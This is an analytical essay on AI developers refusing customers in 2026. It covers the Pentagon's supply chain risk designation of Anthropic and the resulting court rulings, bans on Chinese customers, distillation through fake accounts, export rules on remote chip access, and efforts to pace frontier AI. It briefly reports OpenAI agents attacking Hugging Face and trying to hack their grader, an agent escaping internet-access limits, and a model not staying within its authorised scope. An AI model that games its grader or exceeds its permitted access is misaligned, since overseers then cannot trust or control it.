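Some parts of the government took much longer than others to replace Claude. Several civilian agencies blocked access within days, while the defence department gave its own offices 180 days, until 1 September. Cloud providers and the department had to test each new Claude model before it could enter the department's systems, and Anthropic's original security clearance had taken 18 months. A replacement would presumably need similar checks, although a supplier that already had clearance could finish sooner. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court ruling on 25 September let the department continue removing Claude, so the work was apparently still unfinished then.

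### Two courts, two statutes

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). One designation rested on Section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns military procurement, and the other on Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
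|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked the president's and Hegseth's directives and the Section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Held that the directives and the Section 3252 designation were unlawful |
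| 25 September | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin held that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not that kind of threat. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In a memorandum, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The department could still choose another supplier, but it could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic for its criticism.

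In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas applied a broader definition. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Katsas held that training a model to decline certain tasks counted as manipulation. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but the test was "what Anthropic does, not why". He also rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions.

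The two courts describe Anthropic's technical control differently, but they mostly address different stages. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not reach a model already installed on the department's systems. Katsas was worried about training before installation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Both can be right, because a company that cannot reach an installed model still decides how to train the next one. The department can test the next model before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why such tests would be inadequate.

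The courts also interpreted past incidents differently. Katsas pointed out that restrictions in Claude had already stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin described one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive raised a question with a contractor, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

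Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She wrote that Congress had passed the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the designation.

The two decisions leave Anthropic partly excluded from government work. Military contractors must still keep its products out of defence work covered by the order (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*), but the September ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C.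 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether the refusals were empty gestures

In June 2020, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill called the facial recognition pledges largely symbolic because the three companies were not big suppliers to the police. Her judgement holds up well with respect to police access to the technology. Unit 8200 also seems to have kept its recordings, and the defence department had another developer under contract the same day.

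The Anthropic case is harder to judge by this measure. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, a rival had nothing to replace, and Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little. They might still have mattered under a later secretary with other plans, or if officials defined mass surveillance more narrowly than Anthropic did. The department fought hard to remove two limits that it said it had no wish to cross, which suggests that it cared mainly about who would set them.

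Symbolic refusals can still be useful if they lead others to adopt the same rule. Amazon's one-year moratorium was meant to give Congress time to pass such a rule, but it passed none that year. The companies' norms have also been easy to reverse. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage, Google let its contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. City bans on facial recognition are better evidence of a norm because they bind the buyer, but San Francisco passed the first in 2019, before any of the three companies acted.

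The refusals did better at keeping the companies out of work they objected to. Microsoft no longer provides the services it disabled, and Anthropic has not agreed to either use it refused. Their employees and customers may value that even if the surveillance continues elsewhere.

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful uses

Critics of Anthropic object to the refusal itself, whatever its effects. They argue that elected officials, unlike a private company, answer to voters for how the military fights. Michael said after the September ruling that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no company could "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Thayer (2026) makes a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline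 its business, but he worries about the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

That uncertainty could be serious, because a commander who discovers during an attack that a system will not perform a task cannot look for another vendor then. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits. Lin regarded this as an offer to relax the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But a general who had to make that call might reasonably see it as asking for permission.

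Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied in court that the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. An aircraft maker that sells only transport planes does not veto bombing, because the air force can buy bombers elsewhere. The objection to private vetoes is therefore strongest when a supplier has no rivals or can interfere after the sale. That objection gives the department good reason to choose another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of critical systems, but it does little to justify telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

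A supplier that wants to enforce its limits needs to see what the customer is doing and be able to stop it, as Microsoft partly could. A military buyer has good reason to avoid such a supplier, since a company that can cut off surveillance can also cut off a system during a war. Contracts like Nimbus and the department's "any lawful use" clause remove that power in advance. Under these terms, a company has to decide what it will refuse before it signs, when a rival can most easily take the contract.

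## American AI developers and cloud providers that refuse Chinese customers

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve customers in China for any purpose, a broader refusal than in Anthropic's dispute with the American military, which concerned two uses. Chinese customers can turn to Chinese developers, many of whom publish models that anyone can download for free. Those developers also train their models on the outputs of American models, so the American companies unwillingly help build the alternatives to their own products.

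### Refusals by location and by ownership

OpenAI never opened ChatGPT to users in China, and the Chinese government also blocks it. Chinese developers still built products on OpenAI's models through its API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. In late June 2024, OpenAI warned them by email that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting on 9 July, according to Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions*. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that no government had forced OpenAI to do so.

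Chinese rivals began making offers to OpenAI's customers the next day. Baidu offered free migration and as many extra tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) as a customer had been using at OpenAI. Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reported that nearly ten developers besides Alibaba made such offers, including the start-up Moonshot. These holdouts could expand almost at once, because a developer that already has a model needs only enough computers to serve more people.

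The block was also easy to avoid. Users could still reach ChatGPT by changing their IP address, which shows where a connection comes from. Developers with products on servers abroad reported no immediate effect, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled through ownership from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. That includes any organisation in which companies from those regions directly or indirectly own more than 50%. A Singapore subsidiary that is 60% owned by a Beijing company therefore loses access, while one with a 40%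 Chinese stake may keep it unless Anthropic decides that the stake still gives a Chinese company control. Anthropic said it did this because Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and because those companies could use Claude to develop competing models.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, which overlooks OpenAI's block. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) more precisely called it the first public ban by a major American AI company based on ownership, and said it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among the companies affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by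 China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. All three make their own AI models, so none would have to go without. Any American developer that checks only a customer's location could also take some of the business Anthropic gives up.

### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese developers with their own models still have a reason to want access to American ones, because distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can save them much of the work. American developers at the frontier have no better model to imitate, so they increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model experiments until it finds a solution to a problem. This now takes more than half of their computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer that copies the resulting answers gets part of the benefit with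 far less computing. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Tech Brew's *AI's biggest rivals unite against China* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 670 exchanges, which could pass for a busy customer's use, so a developer has to look for patterns across many accounts. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation the same month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

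These accusations come from competitors, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But there is other evidence of distillation. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into industry.

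OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded by agreeing to share information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reported that the sharing had begun. A warning about a network of accounts that OpenAI has closed could help Google recognise the network sooner if it reappears there. As these reports describe it, the agreement covers exchanging information but not whom to refuse. The companies still wanted assurance that the exchange would not lead to antitrust trouble.

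Companies have less reason to defect from this refusal than from most. A developer that tolerated distillers would earn their fees but would also be training its own competitors. American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs the country's AI developers billions of dollars a year in profit. But Anthropic's countermeasures might reduce its revenue by 5–7%. It now charges for requests even when Claude detects an attempt at distillation and refuses to answer.

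Anthropic says the measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though the effect may not last. According to Anthropic's September figures, distillers were collecting about 36 million messages a month, so a 99% cut would still leave them 360,000 a month. At that rate, they would need just over two months to collect as many examples as DeepSeek used for its small model, although matching a frontier model takes far more. They can also buy records of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Stricter checks on new customers would not prevent that.

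Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American copyright law does not protect a model's answers, so developers have mostly relied on their terms of service. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it that month, and China has since promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to contain Chinese AI.

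### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

OpenAI and Anthropic can reverse their access bans at any time. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. These export controls bind every American seller, so a buyer refused by one cannot simply go to another. They can also bind a foreign company that owns American chips.

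For years, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could apparently rent time on one in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly say whether that included renting them out.

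National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that after the export controls began, demand for chips collapsed in China and rose in neighbouring countries, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly among the top ten importers. The share of revenue that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A billing address does not show where the chips went, and smugglers probably took some of them into China.

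The Biden administration tried to restrict offshore access in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and did not replace it for eighteen months.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other places. The threshold is equivalent to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five racks of a newer model. A Japanese data centre could rent 700 H100s to a company in Shenzhen without a licence,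 but not 800. A change in how a data centre uses its chips after they arrive may also need a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A chip seller that supplies a data centre must also check the centre's clients by obtaining its screening records, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own any client. If the centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

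Nvidia has separately told buyers that it will not supply those that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This limit is much looser than the government's threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent out 5,000 of them under Nvidia's policy, but would exceed the government's threshold at 758. Nvidia's policy may not be entirely voluntary, because BIS now reads its 2023 rule as covering data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and says that it always did.

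### What the rules still leave open

The new rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks (Baker Botts, *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*). A database entry for the proposal, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, lists it as unfinished but may be out of date. *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes a bill introduced in June that would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, which suggests that they had no general duty to report it.

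It is also unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for everything in its rule. BIS earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to cloud services. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A data centre operator might therefore argue in court that Congress has not yet given BIS the power it claims.

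In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three related bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The table shows where each measure stood.

| Measure | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force; public comments due by 19 January 2027 |
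| Remote Access Security Act | Power for the Commerce Department over cloud access | Through the House, not the Senate |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales to China of chips a generation beyond the H200 for at least 18 months; limits on remote access overseas | Awaiting passage with the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Awaiting passage with the defence bill |
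| Match Act | Tighter limits on chip-making tools | Awaiting passage with the defence bill |
| Customer identification rule | Identity checks by American cloud providers | Proposed in 2024; apparently never finished |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reporting by American cloud providers | Introduced in June 2026 |

The US government's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. A new rule removes that requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An American developer that keeps its weights out of China now does so largely by choice.

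### How far behind the alternatives are

Refusing to supply an AI model does the customer little harm if another supplier's model is nearly as good. Researchers often express the difference as a lag, the time the alternatives take to match what the best models could do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated the lag for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked only at cyber tasks.

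| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, late 2026 | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure compares just two models, and GLM 5.3 is not the highest-ranked Chinese one, so it is weak evidence that the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware says the gap could reach nine months if developers continue to tighten their defences against distillation. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis recently changed the index's methods in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models,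 which may explain part of the difference.

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. If Chinese models are three to six months behind now, that would put them roughly six to twelve months behind.

A Chinese company that loses access to Claude can use a model about as good as the best American ones were several months earlier, and it will often pay less. This delay probably matters little to a company that wants to answer customer emails. It could matter a lot in cybersecurity, because software makers could use the time to find and fix weaknesses before more attackers have the tools to exploit them.

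### Why a downloaded model is hard to withhold

Microsoft could disable the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions because the services ran on Microsoft's own machines. An open-weight model runs on whatever computers the user has, so its developer has no account to close and may not know who the users are. If Moonshot published a model and decided a year later that no army should use it, an army that already had a copy could keep using it, and one that did not could get a copy from somebody else. A new law in China would not recover those copies either.

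Once a developer publishes a model for download, it stays available even if every developer joins a refusal the next day. The refusal can then only withhold improvements. Users of the downloaded model fall behind the frontier unless they improve it or somebody publishes a successor. They also need chips to run it, and a large model needs many.

American companies also use Chinese models. Pinterest and Airbnb have experimented with them, citing lower costs and competitive performance. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. According to the South China Morning Post, the American start-up Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. The holdouts therefore compete with the refusing companies in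 the United States as well as in China.

### Whether refusing builds up the rivals

Critics argue that the refusals create the suppliers that will replace American ones. Radio Free Asia (2024) quoted one writer who warned that OpenAI's block left a vacuum that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had the money and talent to fill. It also cited a Chinese newspaper report that many start-ups had been selling repackaged versions of OpenAI's models and that the block would probably speed up Chinese research. The chip controls may have had a similar effect. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on chips from the Chinese electronics company Huawei, and once it finishes, it will have less reason to return to Nvidia even if the controls end.

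The spread of Chinese models abroad supports part of this argument. They often rank among the most downloaded on developer platforms, and Chinese companies are expanding in emerging markets, according to City AM. But OpenAI's block probably explains little of their success. Alibaba launched its first large language model in April 2023, more than a year before the block, and Beijing's ban on ChatGPT had already left most of the Chinese public to domestic companies. Cheap, downloadable models would have attracted customers abroad even if OpenAI had kept serving China.

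Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese developers do not have enough chips to take full advantage. Hindustan Times reports that each American technology giant has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That estimate is now old and came from the department that runs the controls.

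More recent events also point to a shortage. Zhipu reportedly postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity. Zhipu would have had less reason to wait if Chinese chips had been a ready substitute. China also bought $2.4 billion of Nvidia's less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, which it would have been unlikely to do if domestic chips had been as good and plentiful.

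Both sides may be right, because a chip shortage limits some kinds of supply more than others. It slows the training of new Chinese models and restricts how many customers a Chinese developer can serve from its own data centres. It does much less to stop the spread of a published model, since a company in Kenya, for example, can run that model on American chips. Chip controls can therefore make Chinese models lag further behind without winning back customers who are content with a model six months behind the frontier.

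The shortage may also ease as Chinese manufacturers expand. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, expects about 20% of its revenue in 2026 to come from China, so Chinese factories are still buying equipment. The Match Act targets this longer-term supply.

On 30 November Dario Amodei asked Congress to pass all three bills attached to the defence bill, cut off remote access from China and act more firmly against distillation, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. He argued that tighter controls would help the United States keep its lead and so give its companies room to develop their models more carefully. President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules.

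## The attempt of 2026 to slow frontier AI development together

Slowing frontier AI development is a refusal to build, and it needs nearly every developer to take part because a single company can train a dangerous model that the others have refused to train. In 2026 the heads of several American developers said they wanted to slow down. Two of the companies delayed some of their work, but they and others kept releasing new models, and no Chinese developer appears to have joined.

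### From the open letter to Amodei's three steps

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading developer stopped. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

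In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says such proposals made little sense at the time because nobody knew what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree. He writes that studying them to learn how to control stronger ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In June 2026, Anthropic first offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. The condition protected Anthropic from being undercut, but it also gave each rival a veto. A pledge that took effect once most of the leading developers had signed would have been easier to trigger. A public letter on pacing followed at the end of July, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, and Amodei's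 essay of 12 September took up the phrase "pacing the frontier".

Two developments had changed his mind. AI was starting to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Then, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

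1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. That lets outsiders check what the company does but does not slow it down, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out. Actual slowing came in the second and third steps, which depended on other people. Amodei called some forms of coordination among developers "legally challenging", and he wanted the American government to waive antitrust law for them. For China he described four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

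### What the others replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI answered the same day. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

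These replies committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman made a promise about evaluators, while Musk replied in three words and promised nothing.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), reposted on Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to the plan, paraphrased him as telling developers to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety concerns as evidence that companies could act alone.

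President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. A company could adopt all these measures and still train its next model as fast as before.

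### What the companies delayed and what they released

The table separates what each developer said about pacing from the delays it is known to have made in the second half of 2026.

| Developer | Position on pacing | Known delays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Training of next model put back at least six weeks; 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones; some general releases held back |
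| OpenAI | Agreed; matched the promise on evaluators | Pauses in August and September; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis expressed support | None known |
| xAI | Musk expressed support | None known |
| Meta | Opposed a joint slowdown | A Muse model, by its own decision |
| Chinese developers | No commitment known | None known |

Anthropic's main delay is to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic says it will wait longer if this work is not good enough by January. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期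 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will recover part, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Amodei's notes as reported in Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

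OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own agents. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A company that finds such a fault has reason to stop whatever its rivals do, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether developers would slow down for one another's sake. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence, because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

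Both companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Claude Fable 5.2 and the more restricted Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both defended their releases by saying they meant to moderate the pace of the work, not stop it.

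That defence is partly fair, since a company can sell a model it has already trained while postponing the next one. But each release brings in money for further training and gives competitors something to copy.

Chinese developers published the weights of a new flagship model nearly every month of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 4 November. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance, two universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory posted a road map towards AI that improves the methods used to build its successors. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). But China's safety framework warns about self-accelerating AI, so the government may share some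 of the worry without trusting the proposal.

### How long the leaders can hold back

Suppose that participants lead the holdouts by L months, meaning that holdouts need L months at the usual pace to reach the participants' present level. The participants then slow to a fraction r of their former pace, while the holdouts carry on as before. Each month the holdouts gain 1 − r months, so they catch up after

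L / (1 − r) months

| Lead | Full stop (r = 0) | Half pace (r = 0.5) | Three-quarter pace (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Amodei puts the lead over Chinese developers at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is longer than most of the measured lags suggest. He says the best American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic, acting alone, is therefore roughly in the top row, where a six-week full stop would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic would lose less if smaller-scale research made up part of the time, but it is easy to see why Amodei called the delay "very substantial". If all the leading American developers stopped for six weeks every year, r would be 0.875, and a six-month lead over China would last four years.

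The table shows how long the participants stay ahead, but the world gains less time than that. Suppose participants at full pace would reach some dangerous capability in month 12 and holdouts in month 18. If the participants slow to half pace, they get there in month 24, but the holdouts still get there in month 18, so the danger arrives only six months later. The participants cannot delay the first dangerous model by more than their lead of L months unless the holdouts slow down too. Amodei hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, American restraint alone could achieve at most the lower end of that.

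The holdouts' pace therefore matters as much as the participants' restraint. If the leaders are L months ahead and slow to a fraction r of their old pace, holdouts moving at h times that old pace catch up in L / (h − r) months. With a six-month lead and leaders at half pace, catching up takes 12 months when h is 1. It takes 24 months if a chip shortage holds h down to 0.75, and 8 months if the holdouts use the slowdown to speed up and h rises to 1.25.

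Holdouts that learn from the leaders' models slow down when the leaders do. If a share b of their progress comes from copying new American models, they catch up after L / ((1 − b)(1 − r)) months. If b is one half, the 12 months become 24. Catching up is also easier than overtaking, because a developer that has caught up has nobody left to copy. This is why Amodei wants to combine slower development at home with the tighter limits on chips and distillation that he has asked Congress for. He believes this would get "the best of both worlds" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

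The New Indian Express doubts that controls address the main problem. It describes a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. The outcome depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains and how harmful losing control would be. The column argues that Amodei's plan assumes China will sprint. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe makes the laggard give up sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. This is compatible with the calculation above, since chip controls can slow a sprint without making the laggard less willing to try. But controls that China sees as hostile may also make it less likely to believe American warnings about catastrophe.

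All these figures assume a steady pace, which may be their weakest assumption. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that using AI to do AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, according to Freedom Bunker. If so, a developer that gave up this help entirely would fall to about 60% of its present pace, and a six-month lead would last 15 months. A holdout that automated its research in the same way could move much faster than it does now.

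### How outsiders could check

A developer is more willing to slow down if it can see that its rivals are slowing down too. Checking this requires someone to look inside the companies, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The New Indian Express contrasts this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

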